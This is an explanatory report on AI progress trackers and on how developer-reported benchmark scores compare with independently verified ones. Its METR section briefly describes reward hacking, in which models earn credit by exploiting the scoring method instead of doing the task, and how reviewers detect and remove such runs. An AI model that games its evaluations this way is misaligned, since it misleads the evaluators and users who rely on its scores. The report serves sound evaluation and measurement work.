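# Press releases and verified results as evidence of AI progress

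## What do AI progress trackers record, and what does "verified" mean?

AI progress trackers are leaderboards, databases, indices and charts that collect results from many AI systems to show how their capabilities change over time. Journalists cite them, companies advertise their rankings on them, and forecasters extrapolate from their trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a well-known tracker that includes a public hub of test scores and an index that combines scores on 59 tests into a single capability number for each of 264 models. Another organisation, Artificial Analysis, runs the same set of tests on every widely available model, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

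Trackers record both independent results, measured by a party that did not build the system, and developer-reported results, measured and published by the company that built it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) sorts 4,605 scores, most of the public record on Epoch AI's hub, by origin. Epoch AI measured 23.3% of them, third-party leaderboards supplied 33.9%, developers supplied 26.0%, and the remaining 16.8% had no attribution. The developers' share was 40% on the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to connect older models with newer ones. A chart of progress over time depends most on the data from these benchmarks.

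Developers also tend to publish their numbers first. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where the state of the art is set. Tracker maintainers therefore have to decide what to do with numbers that no outsider has checked yet.

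### What goes into a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark roughly as a set of test tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers adopt as a common way to compare models. For example, a benchmark might consist of 500 programming problems, scored by the fraction solved.

The harness is the software around the model during the test. It controls which tools and memory the model has and how its answers are collected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls it scaffolding and gives the example of a calculator app that helps a model with mathematics.

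Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, settings, tools and computing budget. Too little of it hides some of the model's abilities, but tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score inflates that score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to tune their prompts on separate questions, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them.

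Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the analogy of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key, so that the score alone doesn't show which student reasoned.

The usual defence is a hidden test set, whose questions the organisers keep from the public so that no model can have trained on them. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has set up such a test bed, where developers volunteer their models for evaluation on unseen data. But Angulo and colleagues count five ways answers can reach a model, and hiding the questions prevents only one. If doctors write a private genetics test from published case reports, the reports are probably already in the training data. A model with web access can also look up answers during the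 test.

### One score, from test run to forecast

An imaginary company, Larch, tests its new model on a public benchmark of 500 software bugs. Its engineers write a prompt, build a harness, set the model to its highest reasoning effort and start the run. The test environments for 23 of the bugs fail to start, so the model attempts 477 and fixes 391. That is 82.0% of the bugs it attempted, or 78.2% of the full 500. Similarly, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI. At this stage Larch still has all its records, including the logs, the failed runs, the prompts it tried and dropped, and the cost of each fix.

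In its launch post, Larch reports only one of its results, 82%, which it calls "a new state of the art in agentic coding" and compares with a rival's 76%. The rival's developer measured that 76% three months earlier, on all 500 bugs and with a simpler harness. Larch does not mention the 23 bugs missing from its own test, or the two other benchmarks on which its model came second.

Real posts are selective in much the same way. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, and 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in the posts of a single developer. Developers also describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the posts that cited it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under cost-efficient intelligence. Comparisons can also be out of date. In *Can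 You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan showed that Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus with a table comparing it to OpenAI's figures for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI was by then selling a better version, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think Anthropic's choice unreasonable, since OpenAI had published those figures at GPT-4's release, but many readers drew the wrong conclusion from the comparison.

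The news story then reads, "AI now fixes four out of five software bugs." It leaves out the benchmark's name and the fact that Larch did the measuring. The evidence is mixed on how typical such stories are. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis that found coverage often takes industry claims at face value, and another, of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, that found reporting does not necessarily feed the hype.

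Next, someone adds a row to a tracker, with the model, the benchmark, 82.0, a date and perhaps a link. Angulo and colleagues describe a score as a joint property of the model, the harness, the elicitation budget, the sample of questions and the state of contamination, but note that leaderboards publish only the model and the score. The original documents often omit the other facts too. Two coders from outside their team went through 41 model releases and evaluation papers and found an elicitation budget in 13% of them. The coders often disagreed about when a given item applied to a document, so the figure is rough, but only a large error would change the conclusion that these documents often omit such facts. Some trackers do keep provenance, the record of who produced a result and how. Epoch AI gives a source for every outside score and publishes the full logs of most of its own runs. For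 Larch's row, a source link would take the reader to the launch post but not to the logs of the run.

On a chart, the row becomes a point. If it is the highest so far, it raises the frontier line, which joins the best result known at each date. Unless the chart's maker marks developers' scores differently, Larch's announced 82% looks the same as a score that an outsider measured. Epoch AI calculates its index by fitting all models and all benchmarks together, so a model's index value can change when other models' results come in, even if nobody has tested that model again. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores. It reduces the effect by including its own runs and independent leaderboards, whose results appear whether or not they are favorable to the model.

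Finally, a forecaster may extend the chart. The best score was 70% in January and 82% in July, so a straight line gives 94% by the following January. Had Larch counted the 23 missing bugs as failures, the same line would have reached 86.4%. The forum essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes a deeper problem with the straight line. "Fraction completed" on a mix of tasks can loosely rank models and mark milestones, but equal steps in the score need not be equal steps in ability. Zhu measured how much this can matter by estimating how fast the price of AI fell for a given level of capability, inferred from benchmark scores, and then removing six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models hardly moved (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price decline ranged from about 29% to about 59% a year, depending on the treatment of measurement error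 and whether the suspect benchmarks stayed in. Forecasts depend on the distances between scores, which are much more sensitive to these choices than the ranking is.

### The kinds of claim that trackers take in

Larch's 82% score comes from a public test. Anyone with access to the model can check the score by running the same questions, but a developer may have trained its model on them, deliberately or not.

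A score on a hidden test is harder to contaminate, but it is also harder to check, because outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions. To test a commercial model, the holder must usually send the questions to someone else's servers. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service often gives weaker data-security guarantees than third-party hosts do, which may discourage evaluators from using it for private benchmarks.

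A one-off feat, such as proving an open conjecture or discovering a drug candidate, has no test set or percentage score, so checkers examine the result itself. Mathematicians read the proof, or a computer program checks every step of a version written in a formal language such as Lean. For a drug candidate, another laboratory repeats the experiment. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who announces it, but the announcement may leave out how many other problems the system failed on and how much help people gave it. Both matter when using the feat as evidence of a trend.

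Claims about use inside a company, such as "our model now writes most of our code", are the hardest to check. They depend on the company's records and its definition of "writes", and outsiders have nothing to rerun unless the company gives them access.

### Four questions behind the word "verified"

A verified result is one that a named party other than the developer has checked by a stated procedure. The name and the procedure matter because "verified" has no settled meaning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge. In practice, "verified" may refer to any of four questions about a result, and a good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

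| Name | Question | Larch's 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the developer really obtain the number? | Yes. The logs show 391 fixes in 477 attempts. |
| Repeatability | Can someone else obtain it again? | Unknown until an outsider runs the test. |
| Comparability | Can a reader compare it with other numbers? | Not with the rival's 76%, which covers all 500 bugs and a different harness. |
| Validity | Does it show what people say it shows? | It shows skill on one collection of bugs, not on software bugs in general. |

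Checking that a result is authentic depends mostly on records. In its guide, the International Network asks testers to keep the model's full inputs and outputs, the version of the model and of the test code, and every setting. If a developer publishes none of this, a tracker has to rely on the developer's word. Chan thinks that outright fraud is rare and that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct" even when the headline misleads. This is one experienced evaluator's judgement from 2024, not a count of cases.

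In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the computing society ACM calls a result *reproduced* when a different team gets it with the original team's materials, and *replicated* when a different team gets it with materials it built independently. Replication is the stronger check, since a bug in the original code would also affect a reproduction. But a replication can fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not confirm this because testers often do not publish their prompts. The case looks like an exception, since Epoch AI also found that developers' scores on this test generally match independent runs.

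Chance also limits what a repeat test can show. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and when Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch could not distinguish any of the differences from noise. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) split leading models' saved answers to mathematics problems into halves and compared the models on each half. Of the 32 orderings in the first half, 24 held in the second and eight reversed. A careful repeat may well confirm a score to within a few points without settling which of two models is better.

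Scores most often fail to be comparable because they come from different harnesses. According to Epoch AI, changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, more than the six points that separate Larch from its rival. The programming interface can matter as much. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between two interfaces to its own model. The International Network's guide advises scoring every model the same way, but says that how strictly to standardise prompts depends on the aim. A common harness suits a ranking of models, while measuring the best that AI can do requires the strongest harness available for each model, so one column of scores cannot serve both purposes. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns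 that a missing score is not evidence of a poor result, since a developer may leave out a benchmark because leading models have nearly maxed it out, or because of cost or marketing.

Validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists, who first met the problem with personality tests, call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to tests of abstract abilities such as "reasoning" in language models. A result can be authentic but not valid, as when a model really does score 92% on a medical exam but the answer key was in its training data. Repeating the exam would not reveal the problem, because the model would score 92% again. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

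*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition, and that nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested 56 benchmarks to see whether those labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" measure different abilities. If they do, models should rank more alike on two reasoning benchmarks than on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but the correlations were as strong across the labels as within them. This weakens a launch post that announces a leap in reasoning based on one reasoning benchmark. It matters much less for an index like Epoch AI's, whose makers liken it to an IQ test and assume from the start that a single broad capability lies behind most of the scores.

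## Which results do the main trackers admit?

METR and Artificial Analysis would ignore Larch's 82% and run their own tests. ARC Prize and Arena each have one kind of test, so their leaderboards would not include a score on a set of software bugs. Epoch AI runs the best-known coding benchmark itself but accepts developers' scores on some older tests. Stanford's AI Index prints numbers like Larch's in its timeline of model releases without naming who measured them.

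### Trackers that use only their own measurements

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, is a running record of how long a task each leading model can handle. The test set has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled people to do the task and recorded how long they took. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

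METR runs its own evaluations and does not accept submitted scores. Its staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the main set, which they keep separate in line with the International Network's advice, and make six independent attempts at each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the result of a single attempt would have depended on chance for many of them.

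METR also looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review each one and settle its score. This removes successes that an automatic score would count, but the final number then depends partly on what the reviewers judge to be cheating.

METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR has an estimate "that we can stand behind", so a developer cannot suppress a poor result after release. But METR decides when an estimate is good enough and sets itself no deadline. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Since May 2026 METR has also labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at almost everything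 in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks, and small changes in the results can change the estimate a lot.

Artificial Analysis also runs every test in its Intelligence Index itself. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said this was because AI laboratories all prompted their models differently, and the prompt can decide who leads when companies compete over a few points. He gave the example of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google prompted with 32 worked examples for every topic to get a higher score than GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

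Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the November 2026 version of the index, which combines nine tests across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company publishes its prompts and uses them for all models, but it follows each developer's advice on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. If a request to a model fails, the company retries it up to 30 times, has someone review whatever still fails, and does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. Larch, by contrast, left its 23 failures out of the total.

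A tracker that runs its own tests may still test the wrong model. Developers sometimes give Artificial Analysis a private connection to a model before its release, and in principle they could use it to serve a stronger model than the one they later sell. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company therefore runs its tests through accounts registered without its own domain name, which it calls its "mystery shopper" policy. Hill-Smith said that laboratories know about the policy and none has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat. But the check is possible only when the model is sold through a public service. A launch-day score may rest on the private connection alone, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* has a marker for models with "No publicly available API", which cannot be checked this way.

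Many companies host models that anyone can download, and some compress the model or change its default settings, which can reduce its accuracy. Artificial Analysis now has a separate index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves, compared where possible with a reference copy that it runs itself.

The own-runs rule also leaves room for AI companies to influence grading and for estimates to appear as scores. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that counts for 15% of the index, Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, and it ranks all three companies. It spreads the judging over a panel to reduce any bias a model has towards its own family. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who copies index scores into a gallery of models, notes that an Artificial Analysis page may show an estimate while its own evaluation is pending, and that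 the gallery then records the estimate. Someone reading a copied table could easily mistake such a number for a measurement.

### ARC Prize's hidden puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, publishes a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. A model answers puzzles with grids in the first two versions and plays unfamiliar games in the third. Companies had begun to announce their own ARC-AGI scores at product launches and in fundraising, but ARC Prize found that the companies had used different puzzles and prompts, so nobody could compare the scores. It responded with a programme of verified scores.

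ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires verified scores to come from puzzles the foundation has never published. ARC Prize calls this set "semi-private" because testing a commercial model exposes the puzzles to the company that runs it. The foundation requires every provider to agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off because a search query could leak a puzzle. It still expects some leakage over time, and its main remedy is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

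ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and a commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month in gross revenue to qualify. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works on all sorts of tasks, which should discourage it from tuning the model to a puzzle test. This is only partly convincing, since large companies also like to announce good ARC-AGI scores. The threshold does keep out small companies whose services nobody else has tried, but it also excludes any small company that has built something remarkable.

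ARC Prize caps the cost of a run on its semi-private set at $10,000. The cap protects the foundation's budget and limits how far a developer can raise its score by spending more on computing. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run rather than an average of several, which saves money and exposes the puzzles less often but leaves chance in the score. To reduce the effect of chance, Artificial Analysis repeats many of its smaller tests three or five times.

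ARC Prize also limits how long a result can stay private. It publishes a score within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Sponsors cannot extend this period, even if they dislike the score. The rule doesn't cover models that are never released, so a company can test a prototype and shelve it without any public record of the test.

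For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize may report two separately labeled scores for the same model, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. One comes from a minimal harness that is the same for every provider, and the other from a harness that uses the provider's own methods for managing long sessions. Reporting both is a practical way to serve two conflicting aims, ranking models on equal terms and finding the best each can do, but it works only if people who quote a score also quote its label.

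Systems that do not qualify for ARC Prize's verified leaderboard can be listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Scores there are self-reported unless noted otherwise, and the foundation says it cannot vouch for them. Most entries are scores on published puzzles. On the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3, a system called Tycho scored 100.0% for $2,986, while a harness that ARC Prize adapted itself scored 5.2% for $2,912. The gap shows how much a harness can matter, but not how Tycho would do on games that its builders could not study. The board also includes some results that ARC Prize verified on hidden puzzles, among them a 43.0% from June 2024 that cost $40,000, four times the present cap.

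A few community entries can move up. To qualify, a system must be fully open source and run from a single notebook on Kaggle, a data-science platform, in under 12 hours. ARC Prize then reads the code, runs the system on the hidden puzzles and compares its public and hidden scores. It accepts the result if the scores differ by no more than 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, 10 on ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, or 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where they are harder. If a system scored 60% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 45% on the hidden ones, ARC Prize would not accept the score, because a gap that large suggests that the builders fitted the system to puzzles they had seen.

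The test cannot catch a system whose builders have seen both sets of puzzles, so ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and hidden scores across models over the years. If the hidden scores start to catch up with the public ones, hidden puzzles have probably leaked.

### Arena's popular vote

Arena, previously LMArena, rates AI models by public vote. Contrary Research's *LMArena* describes how visitors compare anonymous answers from AI models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Only votes on Arena's site count, so developers cannot report their own scores, though they can influence which models enter.

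Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use, through downloadable weights, a programming interface or a consumer service. It lists a model only after its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. The one exception is for models that people can try on Arena shortly before their official release. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the developer breaks any of these conditions, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again. These rules are meant to stop a company from climbing the leaderboard with a version that nobody else can use. This became an issue in April 2025, when Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 and Arena promised to update its policies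 (Willison, 2025).

Arena keeps changing the wording of its policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, let developers choose the system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes all of a model's answers. An undated version, which appears to be newer, drops that permission and requires models to be available to the global public.

Arena does not stop testing a public model once it has started, and it publishes the score whether it is good or bad. Before a model is released, however, its developer can enter several variants under anonymous names, withdraw any of them, see the results in private, and then release the variant that voters liked best.

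*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined private testing on Arena, using records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reports that a handful of favoured providers could test many variants under a policy that Arena had not disclosed. One provider tested 27 before releasing a model that took second place. Arena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as Arena has capacity for, and that larger laboratories naturally submit more. Arena's written policy now has a section on private testing, but companies with many variants still have an advantage.

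Some of the advantage is luck, which can be roughly estimated from the margins of error for individual scores. In its reply, Arena put these at about 18 to 27 points. A 95% margin of 20 points means a standard error of about 10. If a developer enters 27 equally good variants, the highest score among them will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. In March 2026 fewer than 25 points separated the four leading companies on Arena, so luck alone could reorder the top of the table if Arena carried the private scores over to the leaderboard.

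Arena's current rule largely corrects for luck in pre-release testing. Arena marks a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, which aren't affected by a variant's earlier luck. But voters may also prefer a variant for qualities such as tone or length, and that preference will show up in the fresh votes too. A company that tries 27 styles and keeps the most popular one can raise its Arena rating within the rules without necessarily building a more capable model. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the developer to help it improve the model, which favours the companies that test most.

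### Trackers that collect other people's scores

Some trackers run all of their evaluations themselves and others run none, while Epoch AI runs some. Of the 59 benchmarks in its capability index, it runs 13, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' reports for 14. It runs SWE-bench Verified itself, so a developer's score on that benchmark would not enter the index. The developer-reported benchmarks are mainly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which Epoch AI added because a wider range of difficulty makes its estimates more precise. Easy tests are needed to compare weak early models, and the surviving scores on them are often in developers' papers.

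Epoch AI relies on the maintainers of outside leaderboards to verify submitted results, so in effect it adopts their admission rules. These leaderboards include ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and METR's time horizons, so ARC Prize's revenue threshold and METR's decisions about cheating both affect Epoch AI's index. If METR and Epoch AI both report a jump in ability, the two findings are not fully independent. The outside group also includes GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI built. A developer's score for its own model on its own benchmark is a developer-reported result, even if it comes from a leaderboard.

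Epoch AI guards against cherry-picked scores by adding its own runs and results from independent leaderboards. This works well for recent models, which tend to have scores from many sources, but less well for old ones. Epoch AI includes any model with at least four scores from 2023 or later, and the rule as written does not require any of the four to come from someone other than the developer. Zhu also finds that developers' scores are especially common on the benchmarks that link old models to new ones. The early part of the trend therefore probably depends more on developers' reports than the recent part does.

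Epoch AI's index also uses only the highest score when a model has several results on one benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosting companies. This makes sense for tracking the frontier, because the aim is to capture the upper end of what a model can do. But it favours models that people have tested in many configurations, just as 27 attempts on Arena give a better chance of a high score than one.

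In its own runs of GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, Epoch AI gives no credit if the model does not write its answer in the required format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing among four options would give 25%. Artificial Analysis is more lenient on multiple-choice tests and tries a series of fallback patterns to find the model's answer. Neither method is wrong, but they measure slightly different things, and weak models will score lower under Epoch AI's.

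The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's annual survey, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), mostly compiles results from elsewhere. It gives sources for its charts but not for its timeline of model releases, which lists GPT-5.1 at about 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified without identifying who ran the test. Readers therefore can't tell whether that score is subject to the chapter's warning that some models do worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

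Three of the chapter's headline findings rest on Arena data: the top companies have converged, downloadable models have fallen further behind closed ones, and the gap between the United States and China has almost closed. Stanford HAI discusses the criticism of Arena but still uses its ratings. It gives the gap between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7%, which is the American model's 39-point lead divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. A percentage of an Arena rating has little meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Under the usual chess formula, the leader's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) for a lead of d points. For 39 points, that is about 56%, a small but noticeable edge.

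The chapter's main chart shows the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified as a percentage of the human baseline. The rise reported in the text, from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, therefore does not mean that AI fixed almost every bug in the test.

Before these trackers, many researchers looked up the state of the art on Papers with Code. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) compares it to Wikipedia. The site was a wiki that linked papers to their code, with a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric. Coursera puts its size at more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Each result needed a paper, and readers could use the linked code to rerun the experiment. But the scores came from the papers, so the inventors of a new method usually reported its results. Papers that used different settings could also appear in the same table.

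Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. The data survive as a frozen archive, and the old address leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CodeSOTA offers its own leaderboards as a replacement, so it benefits from emphasizing the loss. Someone at Hugging Face, posting as nielz_r, has since started a revival, described in *Reviving Papers with Code*. AI agents build the leaderboards from papers, and for now nielz_r verifies the results alone. One person could hardly rerun every model, so "verifying" probably means checking that an agent copied the right number.

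### Corrections and money

Trackers make mistakes, and the better ones record their corrections. In March 2026 METR corrected a mathematical error in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements, and noted the correction in a dated log on the results page. Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its index and lists what changed. In September 2026, for example, it raised the time limit for checking answers on SciCode, a science coding test, from 60 to 300 seconds because it had been failing correct programs that ran slowly. It then regraded the results.

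FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 43% of those in the first version of its lower tiers turned out to be faulty. Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that 57%, the share of problems that are not faulty, counts as 100%. A raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. This assumes that models earn no credit on the faulty problems. If a model also has a score on the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only that score.

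Replacing tests is a more drastic correction. Artificial Analysis went from version 4.0 of its index in January 2026 to version 5.0 in October, and in October alone it removed four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Hill-Smith said in the Latent Space interview that laboratories aim for whatever the industry measures, so scores on a popular test can rise faster than general ability, and that the only remedy is to keep building new tests. Scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable, so anyone who wants a long trend has to rerun old models on new tests or estimate how they would have done.

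ARC Prize and Arena can also remove entries. If someone manipulates a test, ARC Prize may strike the result, announce the removal, and bar the party from future testing. Arena keeps a public changelog of its methods and a list of the models it has retired. It also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so outsiders can audit the leaderboard.

Many trackers depend in some way on the companies they rank. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories, five of which sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. It discloses its donors, gives them no early access to the hidden puzzles, and requires staff with an interest in a laboratory to stay out of decisions about that laboratory. A panel of three academics reviews its methods but not individual results.

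Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to businesses and private testing to AI companies. Nobody can pay for a place on its public site, according to an interview on the Latent Space podcast. Artificial Analysis lists the podcast's host, Shawn Wang, among its investors, so he was not a neutral interviewer.

Arena began as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company whose customers include AI laboratories. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that this gives Arena a strong reason to be fair, since any suspicion of favouritism would damage the ranking its customers pay for. That argument holds for favours outsiders would notice, but the private testing described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* went on for months before outsiders documented it.

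Epoch AI relies mainly on philanthropic grants and donations, but it also receives some dedicated grants and commissioned work for particular benchmarks. Before accepting paid work, it asks whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes.

| Tracker | Who runs the test | Developer-reported results | Labels | Corrections | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (capability index) | Epoch AI for 13 benchmarks, outside leaderboards for 32, developers for 14 | Yes, mainly on older benchmarks | Source and link for outside scores on its hub | Recalculates the index, rescales scores for known errors | Grants, donations, some commissioned work |
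| METR (time horizons) | METR | No | Warning on estimates above 16 hours | Dated log of updates | METR is a nonprofit; its results page names no funders |
| ARC Prize (verified leaderboard) | ARC Prize, on hidden puzzles | No | "Verified" badge, name of harness | Removes invalid results and announces it | Donors, including AI laboratories |
| ARC Prize (community leaderboard) | Mostly the people who submit | Yes | Self-reported unless noted, name of puzzle set | Light review; ARC Prize decides what qualifies | Same foundation; up to $2,500 back for a verified record |
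| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | No, but some pages show estimates | Marker for models with no public interface | Numbered versions, regrading | Subscriptions, private testing for AI companies, investors |
| Arena | Visitors vote, Arena calculates ratings | No, but developers can choose among privately tested variants | "Preliminary" until enough fresh votes | Public changelog, removal of models | Customers, including AI laboratories |
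| Stanford HAI (AI Index) | Others | Yes | Sources under charts, none in the release timeline | New edition each year | Run by a Stanford institute |
| Papers with Code (closed 2025) | Mostly the papers' authors | Yes | Links to paper and code | Wiki edits; now a frozen archive | Meta, until it closed the site |

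## How often do developers' own scores agree with independent ones?

A tracker that includes developer-reported results, as Epoch AI's index does for some benchmarks, depends on those results being close to what an independent evaluator would measure. Few people have tested this systematically, and nobody has checked most published scores against independent ones. On one simple science test, developers' scores are within a point or two of independent ones on average. Across a wider range of benchmarks, they are about five points higher.

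### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question test of graduate-level science, with its own. It took the best-performing model it had run from each developer, all released between 2023 and 2025, and looked up the score in the developer's paper, blog post or documentation. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure, which Mistral had endorsed. The table reproduces the results and adds the difference between each pair of scores.

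| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
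| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 (third party) | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score to get z. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large, in either direction, if the developer's figure came from the same distribution as Epoch AI's. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.32. Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by letting a model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

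Eight tests of this kind could easily miss a moderate exaggeration. A difference is significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. That threshold is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1. If a developer had inflated a score by five points, a test with a typical standard error of 2.7 points would detect it slightly less than half the time.

Epoch AI did not pool the eight differences, but a rough calculation from its table puts the developers' figures 0.7 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1.0. The true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2 to 2.5 points. Without Mistral, whose figure came from someone else, the average rises to 1.1 points and the standard error stays at about 1.0.

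Those standard errors are probably too large for this comparison, though. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which gives 3,168 answers per model. For a model that gets 84.5% right, random variation in the answers alone would produce a standard error of at most 0.6 points, but the table lists 2.2 for GPT-5. The rest must come from uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, which matters little when both parties use the same questions. The developers' figures also vary by chance, which Epoch AI's test doesn't account for, but the differences in the table still vary less than expected from Epoch AI's standard errors.

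Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seventh, DeepSeek's, is 0.2 points lower. The developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 0.4 estimated from the spread of the seven differences, so developers may have a small but real advantage in their own tests. Seven models are too few to be sure, and a one-point advantage would barely be visible on most charts.

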